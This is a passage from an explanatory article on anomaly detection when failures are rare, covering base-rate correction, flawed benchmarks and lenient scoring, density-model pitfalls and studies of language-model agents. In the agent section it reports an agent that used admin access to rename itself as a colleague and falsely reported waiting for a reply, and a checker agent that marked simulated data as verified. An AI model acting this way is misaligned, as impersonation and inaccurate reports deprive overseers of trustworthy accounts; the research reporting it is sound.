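A common remedy is *oversampling*, which repeats the anomalies in the training data until they make up, say, half of it. Engineers can also discard normal records or give each anomaly more weight. These methods keep the normal records from dominating training, but they add no information. A detector trained on ten recorded pump failures, repeated a thousand times each, still has only ten failures to learn from, and it may learn something peculiar to those ten, such as the time of year they happened.

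Rebalancing also changes what the detector's scores mean. If half of the training examples were anomalies, a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of an anomaly only where half of all cases are anomalies. To correct a score s for a real base rate b, multiply the odds:

true odds = s/(1 − s) × b/(1 − b)

A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of nine to one. At a base rate of one in 10,000, those odds are multiplied by 1/9,999, so the true odds are about 0.0009 and the probability of an anomaly is about 0.09%. The score would have to be 0.9999 for the probability to reach 50%.

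The correction leaves the cases in the same order, so it does not affect the AUROC or the results at a fixed number of false alarms per day. It matters when software treats the score as a probability. Without the correction, an agent told to shut down a reactor whenever a fault is more likely than not would shut it down at a score of 0.9, when the odds against a fault are about 1,100 to one.

The corrected probability can be no more accurate than the base rate used to calculate it, and the rule of three shows how uncertain that rate may be. If the true rate is ten times lower than the estimate, the true probability is about ten times lower too. The formula also assumes that 90% of cases scoring 0.9 in balanced data are anomalies, which nobody can check properly with ten recorded failures.

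### Staged attacks, simulated faults and doubtful labels

*Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Luo, Xiao and colleagues, 2020), a survey covering industrial plants, power grids, vehicles and aircraft, reports that the shortage of labelled anomalies has led researchers to use methods that need few or no labels. Testing such a detector still requires anomalies, so researchers often produce them deliberately.

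SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore built for security research. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) describes the plant's dataset as 11 days of recordings with 41 staged anomalies, which take up 12.33% of the test data. Real waterworks are under attack far less of the time. A detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate would have a precision of 93% on this test data, but less than 1% at a base rate of one in 10,000.

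Forty-one attacks are also too few to measure sensitivity precisely. A detector that catches 37 of them has a measured sensitivity of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 96%. That interval applies only to the kinds of attack the researchers thought to stage.

The Tennessee Eastman simulator avoids the shortage by producing faults on demand, always labelled correctly. In the most widely used test files, however, the fault begins eight hours into a 48-hour run, so five-sixths of the readings are faulty. Repeated runs of one fault also differ mainly in their random noise. Five hundred simulated sticking valves are much more alike than 500 valves that stuck in real plants for different reasons, and a detector may do well on the simulated valves but be unable to recognise the next real one that sticks.

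In network security, many researchers have used CIC-IDS2017, a Canadian dataset that covers five working days in 2017. Its creators carried out attacks while software imitated the activity of office staff. Researchers who later re-examined the raw traffic found that the processing software had made mistakes in dividing it into connections. They also found some attack traffic labelled "normal" and some connections labelled as attacks although they had carried nothing harmful.

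Small labelling errors matter more when anomalies are rare, for the same reason that small false-alarm rates do. If one record in 10,000 is a real attack and the labelling process wrongly marks one normal record in 1,000 as an attack, about 10 in 11 of the records labelled as attacks are normal traffic. A detector trained on these labels would mostly learn the labelling mistakes, and a perfect detector tested against the same labels would appear to miss 91% of attacks.

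In medicine, specialists may disagree about the correct label for the same patient. No single test can determine whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers apply a written definition to the medical record. Wong and colleagues' definition, for example, depends partly on doctors' orders for cultures and antibiotics. A detector trained on labels like these learns, in part, to predict when doctors will suspect sepsis, and adding more records labeled the same way would not fix this.

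### How random guessing came out on top

For years, a lenient scoring rule also made published detectors look much better than they were. Papers on time-series anomalies usually report the *F1 score*, which combines precision P and sensitivity S into one number, 2PS/(P + S). Many first apply *point adjustment*, a rule from 2018 that counts every reading in an anomaly as detected if the detector flags even one of them.

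Point adjustment counts every reading in an anomaly as detected if the detector flags any one of them. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) explains that one alert at any point during an anomaly may be enough for a timely reaction. But a single lucky hit can earn credit for hundreds of readings, while each false alarm counts as only one error. In one of the paper's examples, point adjustment raises the F1 score of a set of predictions from 0.32 to 0.85.

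In data where 12.33% of readings are anomalous and each anomaly lasts 500 readings, a detector that flags 1% of readings at random has a 99.3% chance of hitting any given anomaly at least once. Its adjusted sensitivity is therefore about 99%. It raises false alarms on only 1% of normal readings, so its adjusted precision is 93%, and its F1 score rises from 0.02 before adjustment to 0.96 after.

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* found the same thing with real data. On SWaT, random scores reached an F1 of 0.969 with point adjustment, which ranked with the best published methods, and 0.216 without it. Without the adjustment, an untrained neural network also did about as well as existing methods. So the inflated scores may have made methods seem to be improving when they had improved little or not at all.

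Researchers have proposed stricter versions of point adjustment, several of which *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes. One gives credit only if the detector raises an alarm within the first few readings of the anomaly. Another requires it to flag at least K% of the anomaly. A third gives credit only for the readings after the first correct alarm, so earlier alarms score higher. The original method is still in use. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) reports the adjusted F1 score, but notes that it can overstate performance and includes two other scores.

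Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested 11 of the replacement metrics on random and other uninformative scores. The main test used the 250 series of the UCR Anomaly Archive, a newer benchmark in which each series contains exactly one anomaly and the median share of anomalous readings is 0.34%. Lyu also ran six real detectors on each series and counted a metric as failing if uninformative scores reached 90% of the best detector's score.

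A single random attempt fooled any given metric on at most 11% of series, so the replacements are an improvement. But machine-learning researchers often train a model several times from different random starting points and report the best result. When Lyu took the best of up to 41 attempts, the metrics differed widely.

| Metric | Series fooled by one attempt | Series fooled by the best of 41 |
|---|---|---|
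| Affiliation F1, which gives credit for alarms close to the anomaly | 11% | 98% |
| AUROC | 4% | 60% |
| Flagging at least half of the anomaly (K = 50%) | 2% | 14% |
| Area under the precision–sensitivity curve | 2% | 8% |

The cause is again the shortage of anomalies. When a series contains only one, the AUROC of a random score depends heavily on where its high values fall, so it varies widely around 0.5 and the best of many attempts can look impressive. The precision of random alarms stays close to the base rate, even after many attempts. Lyu therefore recommends precision-based metrics, as does TSB-AD, a 2024 benchmark. NAB, one of the five other collections in the study, was an exception, because a precision-based metric also became easy to fool there after many attempts. The six real detectors were all fairly simple, and random scores would have matched better ones less easily.

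Nobody can say with much confidence which detectors are best. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* reaches the same conclusion and attributes the uncertainty mainly to flawed evaluations.

### Why companies keep incidents to themselves

An event that is rare at one site happens more often across a whole industry. If 342 similar plants pooled their records, they would accumulate three million operating hours in a year. But companies have good reasons not to share their records, because a detailed account of an incident can invite lawsuits, reveal a trade secret or show attackers which defence failed. Hospitals have to protect patients' privacy, and rare cases are the hardest to anonymise, because the only person in a town with an unusual complication may be recognisable without a name.

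Even when companies publish something, it is often a written report rather than the sensor readings a detector needs. Readings from another site may also be unsuitable, because plants that make the same product can have different instruments in different places.

Aviation has gone further than most industries in gathering safety reports. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers, including reports of near misses, which Liu and Feng consider essential for training. Voluntary reports show what can go wrong, but not how often, because nobody knows how many events went unreported. Drug companies face the same problem with side effects that doctors and patients report after a drug goes on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the regulatory guidance is to use the rule of three rather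 than calculate frequencies from such reports.

### Asking people to label the right cases

Sometimes the records contain anomalies that nobody has labelled. *Active learning* reduces the work of finding them. The detector selects the cases whose labels would be most useful, a person labels those cases, and the detector trains again with the new labels.

Analysts can save a lot of time by labeling records that a detector selects instead of records chosen at random. If one record in 10,000 is an anomaly, an analyst who labels at random has to read about 10,000 records to find one, which takes about 28 hours at ten seconds each. If 5% of the records the detector selects are anomalies, the analyst finds one in about every 20, which takes a little over three minutes.

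Benabderrahmane, Valtchev and colleagues (2026) use the analyst's answers in two ways in *Refining Decision Boundaries In Anomaly Detection Using Similarity Search*. When the analyst labels a record as normal, their system finds similar records and adds them to its examples of normal behaviour. When the analyst confirms an anomaly, the system moves similar records up the list for inspection. They tested it on 52 datasets, several of which involve intruders who stay hidden in a network for a long time, and report that in the best case it needed 80% fewer labels than ordinary training. But the answers in experiments like this usually come from the dataset's existing labels, which are available instantly and never change, whereas a tired analyst looking at an ambiguous log entry will be slower and sometimes wrong.

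Active learning cannot help with a failure that is missing from the records. Searching for records that resemble known anomalies also favours familiar kinds of attack, so a new kind may rank too low for anyone to check it. The analyst can check a random sample of low-ranked records as a safeguard, but the rule of three applies here too. If all 3,000 records in a sample are normal, as many as one in 1,000 of the rest could still be anomalies. In a network that produces a million such records a day, the analyst could miss up to 1,000 anomalies daily.

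## Can a detector recognise an event it has never seen?

Engineers with no records of a failure can still build a detector by modelling normal behaviour. They fit a model to most of their normal records, use it to score how far each remaining record departs from normal, and set a threshold that few of these scores exceed. The detector raises an alarm when a new observation scores above the threshold. If 0.1% of the remaining records exceed it, the false-alarm rate should stay near 0.1% until normal behaviour drifts.

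This procedure controls false alarms but not sensitivity, which depends on where the anomalies fall. Each way of modelling normal behaviour has its own blind spots, and even a tiny dataset can show some of them.

### Nine pump readings and four methods

The first eight readings below come from an imaginary pump in normal operation, where temperature and pressure rise together. The ninth was taken after the pump began to leak. Its temperature of 63 °C and pressure of 4.7 bar each appear in the normal readings, so a separate alarm limit on each variable would miss it. The scores treat a difference of 0.1 bar as equal to a difference of 1 °C.

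| Temperature (°C) | Pressure (bar) | Gaussian distance | Reconstruction error | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 4.7 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| 57 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| 58 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 59 | 4.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 61 | 5.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 62 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 63 | 5.4 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| 64 | 5.3 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| **63** | **4.7** | **6.0** | **4.2** | **4.2** |

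*Density estimation* asks how probable a reading is. The simplest version fits a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, to both variables at once. If z₁ and z₂ are the distances of the two values from their averages, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between the variables, the combined distance D satisfies

D² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

The ninth reading is only 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in temperature and 1.1 below it in pressure. But temperature and pressure have a correlation of 0.93, so high temperature with low pressure is very unlikely, and D is 6. The estimated density there is about 17 million times lower than at the least likely normal reading. The exact figure is unreliable because it comes from eight readings, but the ninth reading is clearly anomalous.

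An *autoencoder* is a neural network trained to compress each observation into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the original. It trains on normal records only, so it should reconstruct anomalies badly. For the pump, a minimal autoencoder would keep a single number, the position along the line on which temperature and pressure rise together. It reconstructs 64 °C and 5.3 bar as 63.5 °C and 5.35 bar. It reconstructs the ninth reading as 60 °C and 5.0 bar, an error six times as large. However, it would reconstruct 90 °C and 8 bar perfectly, because that reading lies on the same line. It would therefore miss a dangerous overheating that is 11 standard deviations from the mean in the Gaussian model.

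Mantegazza (2024), in *Hazard Detection for Robotic Applications as Visual Anomaly Detection*, used autoencoders to detect hazards in images from a robot's front camera. The system detected every anomaly in two demonstrations, one with a wheeled robot in a laboratory and the other with a drone in a factory, but these were too informal to measure its sensitivity.

An *isolation forest* measures how many random cuts it takes to separate a reading from the others, without modelling normal readings. It picks a variable at random, cuts the data at a random value, keeps the part that contains the reading, and repeats until the reading is alone. Anomalies should need fewer cuts on average over many such trees. The method is fast and works with small samples, but it does poorly here. With all nine readings in the forest, isolating the leak takes 3.5 cuts on average, while isolating the normal reading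 at 64 °C takes 3.3. Each cut uses one variable, and the leak is extreme in neither variable. The method should do better with hundreds of normal readings, which would lie closer together and need many more cuts. Some later versions also make slanting cuts across several variables.

*One-class* methods draw a boundary around the normal readings. According to *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), a detector only needs to know whether a point falls in a sparse area, so these methods avoid estimating the density everywhere, which takes a great deal of data. The smallest circle around the eight normal readings has a radius of 5 and would miss the leak, which is 4.2 from the centre. A boundary that follows the data more closely would catch it. For example, a detector could raise an alarm for any reading more than 2 units from every normal one, and the leak is 4.1 from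 the nearest.

### Training with artificial anomalies

Engineers can also generate the anomalies missing from the training data. Zhou, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks*, train a neural network to tell real normal records from randomly generated ones labelled as anomalies. For the pump, the generated readings might be spread evenly across temperatures from 50 to 70 °C and pressures from 4 to 6 bar.

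Write h(x) for the density of normal readings at x divided by the density of artificial ones, and s for the share of normal readings in the training data. The probability that a training example at x is normal is

η(x) = s·h(x) / (s·h(x) + 1 − s)

This is above one half exactly when h(x) is greater than (1 − s)/s. With equal numbers of real and artificial readings, the boundary runs where the two kinds are equally dense. With ten artificial readings for each real one, the network accepts only places where real readings are more than ten times as dense as artificial ones, so the boundary is tighter.

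Zhou and colleagues prove that the network's boundary approaches the true boundary as the amount of data grows. They report that the method was competitive on network attacks, industrial images and clinical records, and that it beat random guessing on some attacks where other methods failed.

The artificial anomalies don't have to resemble real ones, because they are used only to find the limits of normal behaviour. But the method assumes that real anomalies fall outside those limits, and an intruder who copies files at an ordinary speed and hour may stay within them.

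Scattering artificial readings evenly also becomes wasteful when there are many variables. Suppose a plant has 52 variables, as the Tennessee Eastman simulator does, and each normally stays within the middle half of its range. An evenly scattered reading then has about one chance in 4.5 quadrillion of being normal on all 52. Nearly every artificial anomaly is so obvious that the network learns little from it about the boundary between normal and abnormal readings.

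Adding a few real anomalies to the training data can help more. When Mantegazza did this for a robot's detector, its AUROC rose by 9.6%. An experiment with photographs suggests that the gain may not extend to very different hazards. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "unseen". It then recognised bottles and cans as unseen, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

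Training a classifier to be unsure about examples from outside its categories, a method called *outlier exposure*, can also make it less accurate within them. When Li and colleagues used the method on a classifier of small photographs, its accuracy on distorted versions of familiar subjects fell by more than 10%. This matters for an agent that has to keep working when a camera lens gets dirty.

### When foreign data look more normal than normal data

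If an anomaly is defined as an observation with low density, p⁺(x) ≤ τ, a better density model should make a better detector. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports an exception in *generative models*, neural networks that learn to produce new data resembling their training data. Several types of generative model can also calculate or estimate the density of any image.

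Nalisnick and colleagues trained one such model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density. New photographs of animals and vehicles averaged 3.46 bits and house numbers 2.39. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the difference was about 3,300 bits per image, which means the density was higher for house numbers by a factor of about 2 to the power of 3,300. They found the same result with two other types of model and with other pairs of datasets. However, a model trained on house numbers gave photographs of animals and vehicles a lower density than house numbers.

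*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the failure is most likely when the foreign data are simpler than the training data. The same thing could happen in a plant with 52 independent variables, each following a bell curve. The squared distance of a normal reading from the average, measured in standard deviations, is about 52, give or take 10. If a fault in the data logger replaces every value with its long-run average, the squared distance drops to zero and the density reaches its maximum. A detector that looks for low density would rate this reading as the most normal possible, although a working plant would essentially never produce it.

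The remedy is to test whether a density is typical instead of whether it is high. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes a test that compares the density of new inputs with the densities the model gives to normal data, and raises an alarm if it is unusually high or low. This test would easily catch the frozen data logger, and it caught the foreign images in several of the difficult cases, but not all.

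### Density depends on the choice of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the problem would remain even if engineers knew the true density. If they replace a measurement x with f(x), where f is reversible, no information is lost, but the density changes to

p(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

Density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together. With several variables, a determinant takes the place of f′(x).

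Suppose the period of a pump's vibration is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10 milliseconds. Every period has the same density, so a density detector rates them all as equally normal. If engineers record the frequency instead, the density at 1,000 hertz is a hundred times lower than at 100 hertz, and the detector will rate fast vibrations as more anomalous, even though the pump is vibrating in the same way.

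Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, a reversible change of coordinates can give the points almost any pattern of densities. One such change gives every point the same density, so neither low density nor typicality can separate anomalies from normal data. They acknowledge that people rarely choose coordinates to fool a detector. But coordinates routinely depend on the sensors and software used, and few engineers check how this affects the scores.

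Dividing the density of normal data by the density expected of anomalies avoids the problem, because the factor |f′(x)| appears in both and cancels. But somebody has to state how anomalies are likely to be distributed. Plain density scoring also relies on a guess about this, though an unstated one, because it is equivalent to assuming that anomalies are spread evenly over whatever coordinates the engineers happened to use. Zhou and colleagues' artificial anomalies at least make the guess explicit, and engineers can change it if they know better.

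### What no algorithm can learn from normal data alone

None of the eight normal pump readings is between 59 and 61 °C. They could have come from a plant where 60 °C is an ordinary temperature that nobody happened to record, or from one where the pump resonates at 60 °C and vibrates until it breaks. A detector trained on these readings must treat 60 °C the same way in both plants, so it will be wrong in one of them.

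Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove theorems about this kind of difficulty in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, trained only on normal data, gets closer to the lowest achievable error as its data grow, at a guaranteed rate for every combination of normal and foreign data under consideration. This is impossible if the combinations are unrestricted, because normal and foreign data may overlap, and under some conditions it is impossible even if they don't. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, and that different situations need different algorithms.

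The theorems do not rule out detectors that work under stated assumptions. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) confirm in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that a lack of overlap between normal and foreign observations is not enough to make detection learnable, even under a weaker definition that sets no fixed limit on the amount of data. But they show that detection is learnable in this weaker sense if every foreign observation is at least some known distance from all normal ones. The detector can then safely accept anything within that distance of a recorded normal observation and raise an alarm for everything else.

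This is the close-fitting boundary from the pump example. If anomalies are always more than 2 units from normal operation, the detector never misses one. It raises false alarms in the gaps between recorded readings, including at 60 °C and 5.0 bar in the harmless plant, but these become rarer as new normal readings fill the gaps. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that a fixed amount of data is enough if the normal region has a limited size. But with dozens of variables, filling the gaps could take far more readings than any plant will produce.

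The assumption of a minimum distance suits some dangers better than others. A burst pipe changes the readings abruptly, but a heat exchanger that slowly fouls passes through every state between clean and blocked, so no gap separates normal from faulty. Intruders may deliberately stay within the permitted distance, which is easier if they know what it is. Garov and Chaudhuri offer an alternative assumption, that normal and foreign data don't overlap and the density of one varies smoothly, but this doesn't help with the heat exchanger either.

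### Unusual does not mean harmful

A detector could identify departures from normal perfectly and still be a nuisance, since most of them may be harmless. Sommer and Paxson (2010) made this objection to machine learning for network security in *Outside the Closed World*. They argued that learning algorithms are better at recognising things similar to past examples than at finding meaningful novelty, and that an analyst who learns that some traffic is unusual still doesn't know whether it is an attack.

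Li and colleagues make a related objection to detectors built on classifiers. Some of these detectors raise an alarm when the classifier's label is uncertain, and others when its *features*, the internal numbers it computes from an input, are far from those of its training data. Neither test directly checks whether the input came from a different source. A classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks did not need to distinguish cats from dogs, so it computed much the same features for both. A detector based on those features had an AUROC of 0.537 on dogs, barely better than guessing.

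Larger classifiers also made this mistake. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, detectors based on the classifiers' uncertainty also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones, on average. Another approach measures the uncertainty that comes from having limited training data. In a small demonstration, this method detected unfamiliar inputs less well as the training data increased, because the model became more confident about all inputs, including those unlike its training data.

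Modelling the normal data directly only partly solves the problem. In an example from Li and colleagues, normal values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and anomalies follow one of the same width centred on 2. A detector with a perfect model of the normal data flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. One that flags only high values has a much worse model of the normal data but reaches 0.92, because the anomalies tend to be high.

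Engineers often have such knowledge. They know that a reactor becomes dangerous when it is too hot, and that an account copying files matters more than one printing them. They can therefore ignore deviations they consider harmless, although some of these may be dangers that nobody expected. Lecture slides from Stanford that draw on Sommer and Paxson's paper recommend narrowing what the system looks for, preferring classification to a search for outliers, filtering the alerts afterwards and giving analysts information that speeds up their checks. Most of this advice makes the detector more useful by limiting the range of anomalies it is meant to catch. An agent that can use tools to investigate alarms has another way to separate harmful events from merely unusual ones.

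Some changes should not trigger an alarm. Li and colleagues point out that people often want a system to keep working when its input changes slightly, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. A model designed to give the same answer on both scanners is therefore poor at telling them apart.

### What pretrained models add

*Zero-shot detection* applies a pretrained model to a system without training it on that system's records. A model trained on millions of varied examples may have features that a small classifier never needed, such as those that separate cats from dogs.

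Li and colleagues measured how far this helps with images. They compared twelve models of increasing size, up to a very large version of DINOv2, a vision model from Meta pretrained on images from the internet. Each model had to distinguish images in ImageNet's 1,000 categories from those in ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from other categories. For each model they also trained an "oracle", a simple classifier, on labelled examples from both collections. No real detector of unseen events could have such examples.

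Performance improved slowly as models got larger. Even with DINOv2's features, the oracle's AUROC was more than five percentage points short of perfect. The oracle was a linear classifier, and a more complex one might detect differences that it missed, so Li and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they call this error irreducible.

The best ordinary detectors consistently did worse than the oracle, largely because they couldn't identify the relevant features. On four smaller models, choosing the most relevant features raised the AUROC of a distance-based detector by more than ten percentage points on average. But choosing them required examples of the foreign images, and features chosen for one foreign collection made the detector worse on others. Pretraining therefore supplies more of the necessary features but doesn't identify which of them the next anomaly will change.

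The test may even have overstated DINOv2's ability. ImageNet-OOD's photographs come from a larger version of ImageNet, which Meta had included in DINOv2's pretraining data. The model had therefore probably processed many of the "unseen" photographs before, though without their labels, which would make them more familiar to it than an anomaly on a factory floor.

Mantegazza tested pretrained features on the industrial task of finding defects in three-dimensional scans of objects. They did better than older methods when few normal scans were available for training, but models designed for the task overtook them when there were enough scans. This suggests that pretrained models are most useful on a new production line, before the factory has collected its own records.

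Language models can be overconfident about unfamiliar text too. Li and colleagues tested BART, a pretrained language model that they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right on 96% of familiar examples. Detectors based on its uncertainty, set to accept 95% of familiar examples, also accepted more than 92% of examples from each of two other datasets. One has the same kind of task with different sentences, so accepting its examples would do little harm if BART's answers were right. The other has a different task, which is to judge whether a sentence answers a question. BART is much older and smaller than the language models that agents use now.

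For sensor data, the usual approach is to give a pretrained forecasting model the last few hours of readings and compare its forecast with what happens next. The difference is the anomaly score, much like the residuals engineers calculate from the physics of a process. A plant could use this on its first day of operation. But those few hours are the model's baseline for normal behaviour, so if a heat exchanger has been fouling for a week, the forecast will continue the decline, the readings will match it and the score will stay low.

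A pretrained model could do well on public benchmarks without being able to recognise new events, because it may have learned the test recordings, including their anomalies, during pretraining. The Tennessee Eastman simulations and several collections of labelled time series have been online for years, so they may be in any pretraining set built from public data. Removing exact copies is not enough, because another simulation of the same fault looks almost the same.

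A plant's owner may not mind if the model's pretraining data included similar failures. Knowledge of sticking valves from other factories is useful at a plant where no valve has stuck before. A problem arises when someone cites the model's result as evidence about failures that nobody has recorded. A fairer test of whether it can detect those would use private recordings made after the pretraining data were collected, with faults of a kind that earlier datasets don't contain.

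## Do agents built on language models notice when something is wrong?

A detector built from normal records can flag a reading as unusual but can't determine whether it is dangerous. A large language model might help with this because it was trained on a vast amount of text about illnesses, machines and computer crime. If it can call tools, it can also look up the circumstances of the case. An agent built on such a model might therefore recognise a dangerous event even when its own site has no record of anything similar.

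Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026), in *From Days to Minutes*, describe a case in which an agent seems to have noticed that something was wrong. An 87-year-old woman weighed herself at home, and her scale transmitted a reading of 72.05 kg, an ordinary weight that would not be worrying on its own. At least two of the three clinicians who reviewed the reading for the study saw no problem with it. The agent, called Sentinel, looked through her records and found that she had left hospital the day before, was taking diuretics, and had gained more than 5 kg in about two days, which suggested that she was retaining fluid. It rated the reading urgent. Two doctors later re-examined the case, and one called it urgent and the other an emergency.

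That is one case, published by the company that makes the agent. In other experiments, agents have often carried on as before despite having evidence of a problem.

### Evidence that agents see and don't use

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to the unexpected by planting the complete solution to each task where the agent was working. For terminal tasks and software bugs, they added a file called "solution.sh". For everyday chores in simulated apps, such as managing email, they added a command to the help page, with a note that it "returns the complete solution to this task". Three language models attempted each task ten times.

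| Type of task | Runs in which the agent came across the solution | Runs in which it opened or used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal work | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| Software bugs | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| Everyday apps | over 90% | at most 6% |

The ranges cover the three models. The most extreme result came from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, on the app tasks. The help text appeared in 97.5% of its runs, but the model called the command in 0.5% of them. It succeeded at 40.5% of these tasks without the planted solutions and 43.1% with them.

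Engländer and colleagues use the term *environmental curiosity* for the missing ability to recognise and investigate relevant but unexpected observations. A planted solution is only partly comparable to a warning sign. An agent that can do the task anyway loses nothing by ignoring the solution, and it may avoid a file with that name because opening it looks like cheating, a concern that would not arise with a pressure warning.

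One result counts against the cheating explanation for the terminal tasks. When gpt-oss-120b had a larger reasoning budget, it used the solution in 37% of runs instead of 11%. If it had been avoiding the solution because using it would be cheating, more reasoning should not have made it use the solution more often. On the app tasks, use of the solution stayed near zero at every budget, so the cheating explanation could still hold there.

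In other ways, the experiment is easier than real monitoring. Warnings in a plant rarely come with a label, and an agent that passes over a file called "solution" could easily pass over a coolant flow that is slightly too low. On the other hand, a monitoring agent is told to look for trouble, while these agents were told to finish a task. Instructions do help, as agents on the terminal tasks used the solution most often when the prompt required them to investigate every file they discovered. The experiment is therefore better evidence about an agent that is busy with something else, such as restarting a pump, than about one whose job is to examine alarms.

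Engländer and colleagues also found that adding a specialised file-editing tool made agents better at fixing bugs but less likely to use a solution they had come across, in every combination tested. Narrower training had a similar effect. A model trained on the app tasks solved 44% of them at the first attempt, compared with 35% for a version trained on more varied terminal work, but it used the planted solution in only 3.7% of runs, compared with 6.3%. Both models rarely used the planted solution, but if the pattern holds elsewhere, training an agent intensively on an industrial plant's routine could make it worse at responding to exceptions.

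Evidence that contradicts an agent's beliefs is closer to a real warning. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The agent twice received information that should have revealed the mistake.

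Wang and colleagues then examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure became visible. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but continued unchanged. For instance, one agent responsible for checking an answer noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

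Even when agents responded to a sign of trouble, they never fully removed the error. Usually an agent made a new plan or tried again but kept the false belief that had caused the problem, so the problem came back in another form. For example, the cooling agent described at the start assumed that the reactor was cooling because the pump was running. Restarting the pump would have done little to correct that assumption.

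All of these runs failed, so the sample leaves out any run in which an agent spotted a contradiction and recovered. The 61 runs in which nobody acted on the evidence could have come from 70 runs with such evidence or from 7,000, so the study can show what failures look like but not how common they are. Contradictions are also easier to find once you know that the run failed. Claude, a language model, did all the annotation, and Wang and colleagues have not yet measured whether people would agree with it.

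### Closing an alert because a search found nothing

Measuring how often agents miss something requires a set of cases with known answers, most of them harmless. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, built such a set for computer networks, called ALERT-BENCH. They replayed four days of recorded activity, including a multi-stage attack, through the kind of monitoring system security teams use. They then sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, of which 225 came from the attack and 1,022 from harmless activity such as email logins.

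The agent starts with a single alert. It has to decide what else to search for, such as other alerts on the same computer or activity from the same address, and then close the alert or escalate it to an analyst. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common designs, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025:

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and decides.
- ReAct makes up to five searches and uses each result to choose the next.
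- Self-Consistency runs ReAct three times and takes the majority decision.
- Self-Refine reviews its own decision and may change it.
- Chain-of-Verification writes questions that would test its decision, answers them, and then decides again.

All five designs missed a large share of the attack alerts, from 40.4% for Direct-Prompt, the simplest, to 70.2% for Chain-of-Verification, which processed the most text. Direct-Prompt's published scores imply a precision of about 99%, so it hardly ever raised a false alarm, but it closed too many alerts.

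Many of the mistakes followed searches that returned nothing. For three of the designs, Tsegai and colleagues give these shares of attack alerts that the agent wrongly closed:

| Design | No search returned any records | At least one search returned records |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 80.0% | 27.6% |
| ReAct | 98.6% | 30.3% |
| Self-Refine | 96.2% | 37.6% |

An empty search result is evidence that nothing happened only if the search would have detected a real event. An agent also gets an empty result when it searches the wrong ten minutes or gets a user's name slightly wrong. Across the five designs, agents closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records. Of these, 211 (18.4%) came from the attack, compared with 18.0% of all alerts in the sample. An alert closed this way was therefore about as likely to be part of the attack as one picked at random.

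The attacks on which searches found nothing may have been harder to recognise anyway, but a comparison of two designs suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Direct-Prompt and ReAct both found records for 120 of the attack alerts, and they escalated similar numbers of these, 85 and 79. ReAct did worse overall largely because it ended up without records much more often.

Reviewing its own work did not help the agent either. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, fixing 16 errors and introducing 79. Chain-of-Verification changed 157, fixing 25 errors and introducing 132. Self-Refine mostly turned closed alerts into escalations, which raised false alarms from 8 to 65, while Chain-of-Verification reversed so many correct escalations that the number of attack alerts caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the agent had retrieved no new records and had only reinterpreted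 the same evidence.

The available searches were enough to catch most of the attacks. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 (88%) were escalated by at least one of the five designs. Running all five and escalating whenever any one of them does would catch those 199, but it would also escalate 143 harmless alerts and require five investigations per alert.

### A separate challenger and judge

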